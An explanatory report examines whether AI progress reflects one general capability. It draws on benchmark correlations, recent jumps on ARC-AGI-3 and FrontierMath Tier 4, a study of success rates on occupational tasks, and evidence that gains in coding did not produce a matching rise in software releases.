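If AI has one general ability that affects many tasks, models that do well on one test should tend to do well on others. Several studies have found this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 versions of recent models on twelve tests and found that every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked every model identically. Scores on the four tests that imitated paid professional work or tasks with several steps did not form a clearly separate group.

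Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor, a statistical summary of what the tests have in common, explains 75 percent of the variation in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But those scores came from Artificial Analysis, the leaderboard that Zhu also used, so this result is not independent of Zhu's.

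Some tests are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also finds a strong general factor, yet reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. That figure could depend on as few as five models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. Epoch found little evidence that they learned from experience, an ability that many jobs require.

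High correlations do not show that scores jumped together. Suppose developers release ten models in order, and scores on two tests rise by 5 points with each new model. One test gains an extra 20 points at the fourth model, and the other does so at the eighth. The correlation between the tests is still 0.90, even though their jumps came four models apart, because both scores rose over the whole period.

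Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The main factor's share of what the tests had in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but the true change could have been anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points. Models released at about the same time still seem to differ in general ability, but this comparison cannot show whether a particular advance moved all the tests at once.

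Combining the tests into an index does not solve the problem. Epoch's index places all models on one scale of ability, so it assumes a common factor and does not test whether every benchmark jumped. A large gain on a few tests can raise the index while the others barely change. Epoch says it is confident that the index follows a single factor, but accepts that the factor is hard to interpret.

The differences that an index leaves out can also improve predictions. Zhu found that the average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variation in its scores on the four work-related tests. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81 percent. The improvement appeared only with the simpler, linear methods, which were also the most accurate.

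To show that AI benchmarks jumped together, researchers would have to date the change on each one separately and check whether the dates matched. They would need benchmarks that stayed useful for several years before and after the change, and few do.

### Sudden rises on two difficult tests

Scores on two benchmarks rose sharply in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the top score on both. The first, ARC-AGI-3, places AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best model available at the March launch scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports a September score of 62.7 percent for Astra on its standard test software.

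The same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available. The change of software raised the score by 37 percentage points. Only the standard result is suitable for comparison with the earlier scores.

The second benchmark, FrontierMath Tier 4, contains extremely difficult mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 percent at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. But the first score came from 50 problems, and the second from a corrected set of 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) says that the update dealt with errors in 42 percent of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers.

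Those errors probably explain little of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 percent on the whole set would have meant only about 9 percent on the rest.

Percentage scores can also make steady progress look sudden. When every problem is too hard for a model, improvement barely affects its score. When its ability reaches the level of most of the problems, the score rises quickly, and near 100 percent it levels off again. Statisticians often correct for this with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

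log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On this scale, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by about 4.5 between March and July and by about 1.4 between July and September. Both rates are close to 1 a month, so the three standard results fit rapid but steady improvement. Three scores from two developers are too few to rule out a jump, and there is no earlier trend to compare them with.

One model doing so well on both tests is some evidence of a shared cause. It could be a general improvement in reasoning, but it could also be training aimed at each kind of problem. Neither benchmark measures how much the same model improved at ordinary work.

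### Surges in a few tasks, or a broad rise?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary work directly and compares two ways AI could advance. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on many tasks at once.

The researchers gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 written tasks from an American government database of occupations. Workers with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or above counted as a success, meaning that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

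The study found that AI models' success rates rose at a similar pace on short and long tasks and, with few exceptions, across types of job. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 percent.

Across all the models, making a task ten times as long reduced the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, a much smaller drop than in METR's tests. Mertens and colleagues think the difference most likely arose because METR mainly used programming and research tasks with definite answers, whereas their own tasks covered a wider range of work.

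The same progress can look sudden or gradual depending on the measure. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can handle at a fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which means it grew almost fiftyfold over the fifteen months they studied. But because success depended so little on task length, the same progress raised the success rate on any given task by only about ten percentage points. They prefer to measure success rates for this reason.

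These results are the best evidence here that one technology can improve many kinds of work at once. They are also evidence against a sudden jump across all of them, at least until late 2025. The models that made the largest gains on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath came later, so the study can't show whether performance on ordinary work has since jumped too.

It also covered only part of what workers do. The researchers used GPT-4 to select only tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. Every task had to fit in one prompt, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. AI's progress on jobs that involve weeks of files, meetings and changing instructions could be more like its progress on METR's tests, or slower than in either study.

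### From better models to finished work

An AI model can improve at a task without people producing much more of the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of software development. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not increase to match.

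At those rates, developers would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Some of the extra activity might improve the quality of the software, which a count of releases wouldn't measure. But writing code is only one step in making a product. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. If AI speeds up only the coding, the other steps will limit how much reaches users.

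Mertens and colleagues warn that their results measure what models can do, not how employers use them. They gave the models all the information each task required. In a workplace, that information can be expensive to collect, and rules may forbid sharing it. The cost of fitting AI into existing systems may also keep smaller firms from adopting it.

AI Impacts gives another reason to expect measures of economic value to change more smoothly than technical ones. Suppose guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets reached 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the new guns would also be much more expensive, so buyers would gain far less than the jump in speed suggests. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

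AI doesn't fit the example perfectly, because a developer can spend heavily on one model and sell it to millions of customers at a low price. That could benefit many industries at about the same time. Whether their output jumps together depends on how many of them need only a better model. The software study suggests that even programmers, who adopted AI early, need more than that.
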